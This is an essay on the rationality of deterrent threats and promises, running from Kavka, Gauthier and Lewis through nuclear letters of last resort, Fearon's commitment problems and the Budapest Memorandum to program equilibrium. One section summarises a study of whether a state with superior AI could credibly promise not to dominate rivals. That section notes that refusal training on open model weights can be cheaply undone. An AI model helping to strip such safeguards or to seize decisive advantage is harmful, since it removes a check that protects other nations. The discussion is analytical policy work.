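Kavka argued that even if N's leaders agree that they ought to form the intention, they can't do so while remaining rational and morally good. A leader who is disposed to retaliate either doesn't treat the moral reasons against it as conclusive, in which case she isn't good, or is disposed to act against reasons she accepts as conclusive, in which case she isn't rational. She could pledge to retaliate, but in Kavka's view that would only be trying to form the intention, because a rational intention has to rest on reasons for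 the intended act, and all her reasons are for having the intention. Kavka called a person in this position "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". Somebody less virtuous or less rational could form the intention, so a good leader might have to corrupt herself to protect her country.

Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 raises the same difficulty without war or wrongdoing. Someone offers you a million dollars to intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow, and you get the money whether or not you then drink it. Gauthier's argument about the puzzle concerned the choice the next day, but Kavka was interested in an obstacle that comes the night before. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. If you expect to have no reason to drink when the time comes, you can't form the intention just because someone will pay you for it.

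*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) compares this with an offer of a million dollars to drink the toxin immediately. That offer poses no puzzle, since you drink, feel ill and keep the money. A leader who can't intend to retaliate tomorrow might still press a button today that starts a machine certain to retaliate if an attack comes. Deterrence gives her a reason to press the button, but after an attack it gives her no reason to retaliate herself. She can therefore rationally arrange for retaliation that she couldn't rationally intend to carry out.

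Someone who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it ends up a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than never having intended to drink, but a leader who retaliates ends up with the worst outcome of all. One can therefore think it rational to drink the toxin but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier eventually took this position, though in 1984 he defended both drinking and retaliating.

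### How much the threat must achieve

Gauthier's defence in 1984 began with a calculation of when the intention is worth having. Let peace be worth 1 to the defender, an attack without retaliation x, and an attack with retaliation 0. Let the chance of attack be q if the defender doesn't intend to retaliate and p if it does, and suppose that a defender with the intention always acts on it. Without the intention, the defender can expect

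(1 − q) + qx = 1 − q(1 − x).

With it, the defender gets 1 if there is no attack and 0 if there is one, and so can expect 1 − p. The intention pays if

p < (1 − x)q.

Suppose x is 0.4 and the chance of attack without the intention is 20 per cent. The defender can then expect 0.88 without the intention, so the intention pays only if it brings the chance of attack below 12 per cent. If the intention lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the defender can expect 0.95. If it lowers it only to 15 per cent, the defender can expect 0.85 and would have done better without it. The threshold depends heavily on x:

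| Value of an attack without retaliation (x) | The intention must lower a 20% chance of attack to below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 2% |

If an attack would destroy nearly everything the defender cares about, retaliation can't make matters much worse, so x is low and even a slight deterrent effect justifies the intention. But if retaliation might end human life, as Kavka feared, it would be far worse than leaving the attack unanswered. Then x is close to 1, and the intention has to remove nearly all of the danger to be justified. So the more disastrous retaliation would be, the harder it is to justify the intention, even for someone concerned only with expected utility.

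Gauthier argued that if the intention passes this test, retaliating is rational too, even though it does only harm when the time comes. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, forming the intention is rational because it maximizes expected utility, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act.

This looks like wishful thinking, since a claim can be convenient and still be false. Gauthier could reply, as he later did in the farmer's case, that an act is rational if it comes from the way of deliberating that best serves the agent's aims. But one can grant that a way of deliberating is useful and still doubt that its usefulness makes every act it leads to rational.

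### Lewis's two verdicts

The philosopher David Lewis accepted almost all of Gauthier's paper but rejected this last step. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out, without contradiction, because these are two different acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He admitted that the right act might cause the wrong one if deterrence failed, and called this sad.

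Lewis's answer is the simplest, and Gauthier's charge of inconsistency doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't tell a leader how to form the intention to retaliate. If she agrees with Lewis, she already believes that retaliating would be wrong, and Kavka's argument suggests that this belief will make the intention harder to form.

Lewis was more troubled by how to judge the people involved. He supposed that American deterrence really was paradoxical in this way, and asked what to think of the men in the missile fields and submarines. They have protected their country in the best way possible by forming the intention to retaliate, but they are also prepared to massacre people when they have no country left to defend. Lewis had some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thought inseparable from loyalty to one's countrymen. But he couldn't excuse this vengeance, because it would fall mostly on people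 who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear and were its victims too. He declined to give a single verdict on someone who has done right and is ready to do wrong, and thought only a last judgment would need one.

Lewis also warned against applying any of this to real policy. The paradox disappears if a defender can deter by pretending, by making retaliation automatic, by making others fear its uncontrolled rage, or by leaving its response uncertain. It also disappears if retaliation would serve a purpose. He thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence his country practised, and called the supposed nuclear case "completely bogus".

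### Why Gauthier gave up threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdrew his defence of retaliation but kept his defence of promises like the retiring farmer's. The farmer has to keep his promise only once it has worked, whereas a threatener who has to retaliate has just learned that her threat failed. She may have had excellent reasons for making it, but she now knows she would have done better not to. Gauthier no longer saw how carrying it out could serve her aim. If she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat.

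He accepted that a threat can be rational if it belongs to a wider policy. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One price war may cost it more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Fighting the price war is then rational by Gauthier's revised test. The same reasoning can't justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if she carried it out, because no benefits from earlier threats could make up for the disaster. N's threat is apocalyptic, so on this view a rational N can't sincerely make it, even when nothing else would save it from attack.

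Gauthier accepted that drawback. MacIntosh finds it odd that people who hate harm should be unable to deter it for that very reason. In the worked example, a threat that lowers the risk of attack to 5 per cent has an expected utility of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for making no threat. But the worst outcome is worth 0 with the threat and 0.4 without it. Gauthier earlier held that agents should choose intentions by their expected utility. MacIntosh suggests that his later view amounts to choosing them by their worst outcome.

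The later view also rules out some promises that seem worth making. In MacIntosh's counterexample, a partner will make it 80 per cent likely that he cooperates first, provided you make it certain that you will cooperate second. With the payoffs from the caps example, the arrangement is worth 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, compared with 1/3 if neither side cooperates. But one time in five your partner defects, and you must still hand over your cap and end up with nothing. Keeping the promise then leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, just as carrying out a failed threat would. Gauthier's later test therefore rejects the promise, and he had already accepted results of this kind in light of his own example of the gamble.

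A defender of Gauthier could answer that it is strange to promise help to someone who has just cheated you, and that a sensible person would promise only to return help they had received. That would be good advice if the partner accepted such a promise, but MacIntosh stipulates that he won't. The same could happen whenever the other side demands an unconditional guarantee before taking a risk.

### Changing one's mind after the attack

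Both of Gauthier's theories face a more serious difficulty, which MacIntosh calls the reversion problem. Suppose an agent should have whichever disposition serves her best. Before an attack, that is the disposition to retaliate, because it may prevent the attack. Once the attack has happened, being disposed to retaliate can no longer prevent it, and she is better off being disposed not to. She should therefore change her mind before she has to act. Her enemy can foresee this, so her original disposition won't deter him. Mark Vorobej raised this objection to Gauthier's account of deterrence in 1986.

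Gauthier replies that the leader took the risk of deterrence failing into account when she chose her disposition, so considering it again after the attack would count it twice. MacIntosh answers that her situation has changed. Before the attack, the disposition offered a good chance of peace along with a small chance of disaster. Afterwards only the disaster is left, and she can still avoid adding to it. She should therefore drop the disposition, by the same test that led her to adopt it.

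The leader could avoid this by making the disposition irrevocable, as if she had a doomsday machine in her head. MacIntosh agrees that it could be rational to install one, but he doubts that retaliating would then be something she chose to do at the time. He compares her to someone who puts a slow poison in another person's soup, then regrets it when there is no antidote. The poisoner killed the victim freely, but he didn't choose to kill him after the soup was eaten. Gauthier wanted the leader to choose retaliation rationally after the attack, which she can't do if a mechanism overrides her judgement.

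MacIntosh had already raised the same problem for promises like the farmer's. If MacIntosh is right, Gauthier could not save his defense of keeping promises by giving up his defense of carrying out threats.

### Coming to want retaliation

MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change what she wants. The leader starts out wanting as little harm as possible, and sees that she can best achieve this by changing that preference. She comes to want as little harm as possible except where she had to threaten harm to deter an attack, in which case she prefers to carry out the threat. If an attack comes, she will most want to retaliate, so she can choose to do so as a straightforward maximizer. Her enemy can see this and has reason to believe the threat.

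This avoids the reversion problem, because the leader no longer has the aim that would have given her a reason to change back. She now wants to retaliate, and she would be less likely to do so if she gave up that wish. Her new aim covers only enemies whom her threat had some chance of influencing, so she would still hold back if she learned that the threat could never have lowered the risk, for instance because the attacker was immune to threats.

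Lewis had considered something similar in a footnote. He objected that if a leader gives herself a desire to retaliate, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it conflicts with her other desires taken as a whole. MacIntosh replies that she has to revise the whole set, so that retaliation outranks everything else after an attack. This meets Lewis's objection but requires a much bigger change. The leader can't keep her old horror of mass killing and add a special rule for this one case, because after an attack that horror must no longer outweigh her desire to retaliate.

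A person can sometimes satisfy a wish by giving it up, though this may seem absurd. MacIntosh imagines being offered something you badly want, on condition that you come to badly want not to have it. If you only want to own the thing, you can achieve that by changing your mind, although you won't enjoy it. The offer is worthless if you also want to enjoy owning it. But people often care about outcomes they won't be around to enjoy, as when they leave money to their families. The leader originally wanted people not to suffer harm, and they can be spared it whether or not she still cares.

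Another objection is that the leader is acting in bad faith, since she knows that mass killing is terrible and is talking herself out of caring because it suits her strategy. MacIntosh replies that this objection assumes she must always keep her original aim, and that this assumption leads to contradiction. Suppose a hypnotist can give her the desire to retaliate. Her aim of minimising harm requires her to visit him, since that makes war less likely. But if her aim also forbids any intention to cause needless harm, it forbids the visit, because the visit would give her such an intention. MacIntosh argues that one can construct a case like this for any fixed aim. He concludes that there is no aim a rational person must always keep, and that good faith towards an aim requires revising it when doing so serves that aim.

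The contradiction arises only if a ban on having an intention also bans doing anything that would produce it. Lewis rejected that kind of link. He could say that the leader should visit the hypnotist but should not retaliate afterwards, because these are two different acts to judge. MacIntosh has shown that his leader need not be irrational by her own standards at any moment, but not that everyone else must judge her by her latest aims. He grants that retaliating would still cause massive and needless harm, and claims only that this no longer gives her a reason not to retaliate.

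It is also unclear how the change is supposed to happen. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person wouldn't need a hypnotist, because her desires would change automatically when the change served them, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. The comparison is weak because evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while the usefulness of wanting revenge doesn't show that revenge is worth having. MacIntosh can answer that, on the view of desires he shares with Gauthier, nothing shows that any basic desire is worth having, so usefulness is the only standard left. Even so, a real leader can't count on losing her horror of mass killing when losing it would be useful.

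### Anger without a change of aim

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) argues that the leader can rely on her temper without changing her aims. She imagines being attacked after everything she has done to prevent it, and finds that she wants revenge. While imagining this, she decides to retaliate if the attack comes, although she knows that doing so would be irrational. She then acquires the weapons and avoids long reviews that might give her time to calm down. Her enemy can see that an attack might make her angry enough to use them.

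Kroon compares the leader to Smith, who is rational but would become dangerously psychotic if a certain event occurred. Other people know this and avoid causing it. Smith could get treatment but declines it because the condition protects her. Kroon sees nothing irrational in that. If deterrence fails and the leader retaliates, she will have acted irrationally, but in Kroon's view she was simply unlucky. A leader with the same intention whose enemy never attacked would remain fully rational.

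This is easier to believe of human beings than MacIntosh's wholesale change of aims. It also explains why the United States had difficulty persuading people that it would retaliate for a nuclear attack on Western Europe. An attack on an ally might not make a leader angry enough to retaliate, and both she and the enemy would know it. The threat can work even if retaliation isn't certain. If the defender in the worked case would retaliate only half the time, an attack is worth 0.2 to the defender on average instead of 0, and the threat is worth making if it lowers the chance of attack below 15 per cent rather than 12.

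It is unclear whether the leader intends to retaliate or only predicts that she might. She still thinks retaliation would be stupid, and she won't do it if she stays fully rational after an attack. Kroon argues that conditional intentions can rest on emotion in this way, but allows that if they can't, the leader has still made a serious threat. Such a threat is probably enough for deterrence, but it less clearly answers Kavka, who asked about a sincere intention. Lewis had already listed fear of uncontrolled rage among the ways to deter without a sincere intention to retaliate.

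### Four letters in four safes

The British prime minister has to decide in advance what to do after a nuclear attack. The Royal Navy has four submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles, and keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" by hand to the commander of each submarine, and the crew lock it in a safe on board. The commander would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government and killed everyone who could give orders. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The practice was still in place when Keir Starmer took office in July 2024.

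The letter separates the public threat from the private decision almost completely. When a member of parliament asked Theresa May in July 2016 whether she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, she answered yes. An enemy could hear that answer but could not read her letter. What a prime minister writes therefore doesn't affect whether an attack happens, and matters only if one already has. A prime minister who shared the aim of MacIntosh's leader could say yes in public and order the submarines not to retaliate, without making an attack more likely.

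The letters therefore do not create one of Kavka's Special Deterrent Situations. N had to mean its threat because spies might discover a bluff, but a decision that one person writes down alone and seals is extremely hard to discover. An enemy could still reason that any sensible prime minister would order the submarines not to fire, but it would need to be very confident of this to attack. In the earlier game, the attacker held off if retaliation was more likely than not. If retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, so that its payoff after retaliation is −18 instead of 0, a chance of retaliation above 5 per cent is enough to deter it.

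British politicians have disagreed about what they would do. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said in retirement that he would have ordered a launch if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Denis Healey, whom Harold Wilson had named to decide if Wilson was dead, said that he would not have retaliated, because most of the people killed would have been innocent civilians. Healey's reason was the one Kavka gave N. Callaghan's remark fits Lewis's account better than MacIntosh's, since a man who had fully revised his aims would have had nothing to forgive himself for.

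Even a letter ordering retaliation depends on the commander who opens it. By then he has probably lost his country and perhaps his family, and the person who gave the order is dead. He has to decide whether to kill millions of people to carry out a threat that has already failed, and nobody is left to punish him if he refuses. A launch system that did not need his decision would remove the doubt about whether he would obey, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that went some way towards this. MacIntosh later extended his argument to autonomous weapons.

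## A settlement between a rising state and a declining one

Unlike a government that threatens nuclear retaliation, a state whose power is growing often wants its neighbours to believe that it won't exploit its strength later. Such a promise is an assurance in Gauthier's sense, because both sides can end up better off if the rising state keeps it. But no world government exists to punish a breach, and political scientists have used this to explain wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

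### Why states don't settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war causes losses to both sides. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1, whoever wins. A can expect 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.3, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. This range is as wide as the two sides' losses combined, so it exists whenever war causes losses, provided that neither side enjoys gambling. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a division within the range. It explains little to observe that a government expected to gain from the war or that nobody was there to stop it.

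Fearon gives two main answers. States may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and talking doesn't correct this because each has reason to exaggerate. Or they may know everything relevant and still face a commitment problem. He also considers a third explanation, that some disputes are over things nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds it less convincing because states can usually offer something else in compensation. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats these disputes as commitment problems too. The two sides could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots with the same odds, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

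Powell also doubts that misjudgement explains as much as his colleagues had supposed. After a few years of civil war, the fighters know each other's strength fairly well, yet many keep fighting. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted. His occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia made it more certain, and therefore more willing to fight. In the usual models of misjudgement, by contrast, a state that knew its rival's demands would always concede enough to avoid war.

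### A war over next year's bargain

Suppose two states have benefits worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and fighting causes each side a one-time loss of 0.1. If they fight in the first period, the declining state can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 and the rising state 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace avoids the combined loss of 0.2, so a settlement can leave both better off than fighting. For example, if the declining state took all of the first period's benefits and 0.6 of the second's, it would have 1.6 and the rising state 0.4.

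In the second period, the rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by going to war, so it won't accept the 0.4 that the settlement gives it. It would leave the declining state at most 0.4. In Fearon's model it leaves only 0.2, because it makes the demands and the declining state would accept that much rather than fight a war it would probably lose.

| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
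| War now | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Settlement kept: 1 now, 0.6 later | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Most the rising state would leave: 1 now, 0.4 later | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Least the declining state would accept: 1 now, 0.2 later | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to the declining state, so it attacks. A constrained maximizer in the rising state's position would keep the settlement, because the 0.4 it gets from the settlement is more than the 0.3 it would get without one. A straightforward maximizer would break the settlement, and the declining state foresees this.

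Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the rising state's expected gain from war goes up by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while peace saves only 0.2. A peaceful bargain would be possible if the declining state's later chance of winning were above 40 per cent, or if war cost each side more than 0.15. A decline has to be both large and sudden to cause a war this way.

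The same condition covers two other cases in Fearon's article. The first is a large advantage to striking first. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't restrain them, because the victim would be dead. If striking first brings a state a large enough advantage, a rival that keeps negotiating gives it the chance to strike. The second case is a concession that makes the rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The Soviet Union then invaded.

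This problem can arise even when the rising state isn't aggressive and each side is sure of the other's aims. Fearon's declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, rather than an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army, which would let Russia push harder against Austria in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for being left alone, but Austria could not have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

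A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Fearon adds that the declining state could remove its own motive for attacking if it could commit to fight later rather than accept worse terms. But that would be a threat to fight at bad odds, with all the difficulties of the nuclear case. Even a believable threat may not prevent the war. In the example, it would raise the declining state's later share from 0.2 to 0.4, but that state would still do better to attack now. If its later chance of winning were 45 per cent, the threat would raise its total from 1.35 to 1.55 and so prevent the war.

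### Ukraine's warheads

More than 1,000 Soviet nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), which draws on declassified American documents, describes what Ukraine got for giving them up. Russia reprocessed the warheads into fuel rods that supplied Ukraine with electricity for the next decade, Ukraine's oil and gas debts were forgiven, and the United States helped fund the process. The warheads were deteriorating and dangerous to keep, and the Archive considers the trade very much in Ukraine's interest.

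Ukraine also wanted protection. In the United Nations' text of the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They also promised not to use force or economic coercion against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek help for it from the UN Security Council, where all three have a veto. The signatories would "consult" if a question arose about any of these commitments, but the three powers did not promise to defend Ukraine.

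Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. According to Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum*, Ukraine called for consultations in early March 2014, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, boycotted them. The American, British and Ukrainian ministers met without him.

Russian officials gave several justifications. Euromaidan Press' *Key issues of Putin's Press Conference on Tuesday, March 4* (2014) quotes Vladimir Putin's argument that if Ukraine had just had a revolution, it was a new state, and Russia had signed no binding agreements with it. Brookings replies that by this logic Russia would have to reconfirm all its agreements after every change of government anywhere. A few weeks later the Russian Foreign Ministry (2014) argued instead that Russia had kept its promise about nuclear weapons and that the other obligations merely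 copied existing European principles. Lavrov later called the nuclear promise the only legal obligation in the document, though UNIAN's *Lavrov forgets text of Budapest Memorandum* reports that he also acknowledged a political commitment to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and territory.

The history of the negotiations gives Lavrov's distinction some support. Ukrainian documents in the Wilson Center's *Security for Disarmament* (2018) show that Ukraine's diplomats tried and failed to get a robust, legally binding commitment from the United States. Lawfare describes the memorandum as deliberately ambiguous, which let the parties break a deadlock. The English text has "assurances" in its title, while the equally valid Ukrainian and Russian texts use words that mean "guarantees". Ukraine did not register the document with the United Nations until October 2014. In *The Budapest Memorandum of 5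 December 1994*, Grant treats it as unclear whether the signatories took on any legal obligations.

The ambiguity matters most for what Britain and the United States owed Ukraine, and much less for what Russia owed it. Britain and the United States kept the promises in the text, but those promises were too weak to protect Ukraine. The UN Charter, a binding treaty, already prohibited Russia from attacking its neighbours, and another binding text would not have brought anyone to Ukraine's defence. Russia explicitly promised to respect Ukraine's border and then broke that promise, so its commitment failed.

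The timing of the exchange also bears on the theory. Ukraine received fuel and debt relief that it could use in the following years, but Russia's restraint had to last indefinitely after the warheads were gone. Persuasion's *When the West Defanged Ukraine* says Ukraine got only repetitions of earlier Russian promises, which is a fair description of the security terms but leaves out the fuel. The case is a poor test of Fearon's explanation of war, because Ukraine in 1994 was not choosing between a settlement and an attack on Russia, and a rapid shift in power doesn't obviously explain why Russia waited until 2014 to attack.

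### Outside guarantors

Rebels in a civil war face a harsher version of Ukraine's problem, because a settlement usually requires them to disband their army. In 1997 the political scientist Barbara Walter found that negotiations had ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. In the civil wars she studied, talks succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. She argued that the guarantor needed an interest of its own in the outcome, a willingness to use force and some way to show its resolve.

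One objection is that outside powers may choose to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway. Virginia Page Fortna later examined this for peacekeeping missions and found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, yet war was less likely to resume where they went. Monica Duffy Toft raised a different objection. She found that negotiated settlements broke down more often than outright victories, and argued that settlements needed reformed armies and police as well as outside promises. Walter's guarantors got the parties to sign, but it is harder to keep the peace after guarantors leave.

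A guarantee also depends on the guarantor's own commitment to act if the settlement is broken, and the guarantor may have little reason to fight at that point. In the two-period example, the rising state gains 0.4 by breaking the settlement, so a guarantor that was certain to act could deter it with any penalty above 0.4. If the rising state thinks there is only a 50% chance that the guarantor will act, the penalty has to exceed 0.8.

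### Whether the United States could promise restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these theories to a possible future in which the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work well before other countries do. Some writers think this would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may well be impossible, because the United States would have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that feared it might still attack first, as the declining state does. They ask whether the United States could prevent such an attack by promising not to "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival.

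Such a settlement could fail for two reasons. The power-shift problem is that penalties that look severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that American intentions could change. A new president might want to dominate other countries, or the same president might start to want this once it became possible.

The model has a United States that is either restrained or aggressive, and a rival that can't tell which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. The model includes several kinds of costly signal, one of which is spending money now to show good intentions. Suppose war would cost the United States 10 and dominance would bring an aggressive United States 50. A restrained United States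 would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. The rival also learns nothing from costs that the United States would go on paying whatever it did later.

Tying hands works differently, because the United States is penalized only if it breaks its word. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, even an aggressive government holds back. The usual penalty in international politics is an audience cost, which voters or foreign governments impose on leaders who go back on a public commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that it would be large enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country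 gained from it, and other states would have little power left to punish the United States.

The United States might face a larger penalty if it put up assets that it would forfeit by breaking its promise. For instance, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them after a breach. This avoids the question of when to return the assets, since the United States could use them throughout. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter a breach, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

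In the basic version of the model, the penalties work by enforcement and don't reveal whether the United States is restrained. Restrained and aggressive governments accept the same penalty, and the rival holds back because even an aggressive government would now keep its word. A government that would keep its promise without a penalty has no way to show this, because an aggressive one would copy any signal it could send.

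The model also gives the highest risk of changing intentions that a rival will accept. Suppose a restrained government turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. The rival's expected harm from waiting is then p times the harm of being trampled, and it waits only if this is no greater than the harm of war. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as war, a chance above 10 per cent is enough to make the rival attack. A country that elects a president every four years would find it hard to convince a rival that the chance was below 10 per cent.

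Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who doubt that the advantage is possible or that the United States will get it. If a rival put the chance of an American advantage at 30 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then misuse it at 20 per cent, the combined risk would be 6 per cent, and at the same stakes the rival would wait. Modest reassurance could persuade a rival close to the threshold to wait, but it would do little for one convinced that American dominance was coming.

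They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to use them even at their operators' request. The rival would have to check every system it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A seemingly harmless system might still contribute to research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without these limits.

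One modest proposal is for AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they intend their systems to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect this principle in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest think including it would send some signal even if officials could get round it. Public procedures for changing the specification, and limits on who could use unrestricted versions, would slightly strengthen the deterrent against a breach. A guarantee would require a way to make systems follow their specifications reliably, which developers don't have. Even then, if the government could order a new specification, its rivals would have to trust it not to.

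Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, so that a president who broke the promise would have to defy it openly. The law would need careful wording to cover AI systems. A 2014 bill would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. More speculatively, the United States could build weapons that fired only after an enemy attack, or a mechanism to cut power to its own military data centres if it struck first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since a complaint of serious non-compliance would automatically bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

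### Whether a state can have a disposition

The rising state is in much the same position as the farmer about to retire to Florida. The declining state does its part first, by not attacking, and the rising state then has to decide whether to reciprocate. If the rising state were a constrained maximizer, and the declining state could see this, the two could settle without a guarantor.

The declining state gets 1.6 if the rising state keeps the settlement, 1.2 if the rising state breaks it and makes Fearon's harsher demand, and 1.5 from war. It should therefore settle if it thinks the chance of the settlement being kept is at least 75 per cent. If half of all rising states are trustworthy, it must be at least three times as likely to judge a trustworthy state trustworthy as to misjudge an untrustworthy one. The strangers who talked for half an hour before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma managed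 a ratio of only about 1.5. A state that judged no better would be only 60 per cent sure of a rival that seemed honest, and would attack. States may well be less translucent than people, since they have intelligence services to hide their plans and diplomats to present them favourably.

Even perfect insight into the present leader might not prevent an attack, because that leader may be replaced. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone untrustworthy will be in office in the second period, the settlement has at most a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and the declining state still attacks. According to Powell, a faction in power may also choose war because winning would help it stay in power, although the country as a whole would do better to settle. Gauthier argues that an agent has reason to accept constraint because the agent itself gains by it, but the people who would have to restrain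 themselves later may not be those who gained from the promise.

States do have some advantages over farmers. Their constitutions and treaties are public, their officials stay on after elections, and new governments often honour agreements that their opponents signed. A defender of Gauthier could call this a disposition that belongs to the state rather than to any leader. But much of this disposition rests on courts, legislatures and voters who can obstruct or punish a leader who breaks an agreement, so it is partly a form of enforcement. It is also weakest when breaking an agreement would gain the country a lot at a foreigner's expense. A rival can study a state's laws and its record of keeping agreements, but it cannot be certain from them what a future cabinet will decide.

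## Computer programs that can read each other's code

A computer program is easier to predict than a future cabinet, because its code determines what it does in every situation. So if two people each let a program act for them and show each other the code beforehand, they might trust each other's programs even if they don't trust each other.

In the 1980s, game theorists began to study programs that can read each other's code. Binmore imagined players as computing machines that exchange descriptions of themselves before a game, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each found a program that cooperates with copies of itself and that no opponent can exploit, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later arrived at the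 same program and gave the subject its name in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program to decide whether to hand over a cap. A program's instructions are text that another program can read, and each program receives the other's text before deciding. Tennenholtz's program hands over the cap if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise keeps it.

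If both submit this program, the texts match, both programs give, and Bill and Rose get 2/3 each. If Rose submits a different program, the texts won't match, so Bill's program will keep. The most she can then get is 1/3, by keeping too. She therefore has no reason to change her program, and neither does Bill. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs instead of acts.

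In the ordinary game, keeping was better for Rose because her choice had no effect on Bill's. Here his program's act depends on the text she submits, so she can't switch to keeping while his program goes on giving. Each player picks the program that leads to the best outcome for themselves, so neither has to be a constrained maximizer. Once the programs are running, neither has a choice left to make. The program is a commitment device, like the bet that stopped Schelling's buyer from raising his offer.

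Gauthier's translucent farmers could mistake a cheat for a cooperator. This rule prevents that mistake, but it also rejects nearly all cooperators. In Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space breaks the match. Writing the same rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, keep, and otherwise give", also breaks it. Both programs then keep, although their owners had the same intention. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Bill and Rose can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text, but strangers who write their programs separately can't.

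### Cooperating after a proof

A more useful program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its answer, but if both programs do this, neither ever reaches an answer, because Bill's runs Rose's, which runs Bill's again, and so on.

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will give. If it finds one, it gives, and otherwise it keeps. No program can exploit FairBot if FairBot's axioms are sound, because it gives only after proving that the other program will give too.

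When two FairBots meet, Bill's gives only if it can prove that Rose's will, and Rose's gives only if it can prove that Bill's will. The outcome is harder to see here, because these rules are consistent with both giving and with both keeping. Vladimir Slepnev used a result in logic called Löb's theorem to show that both give.

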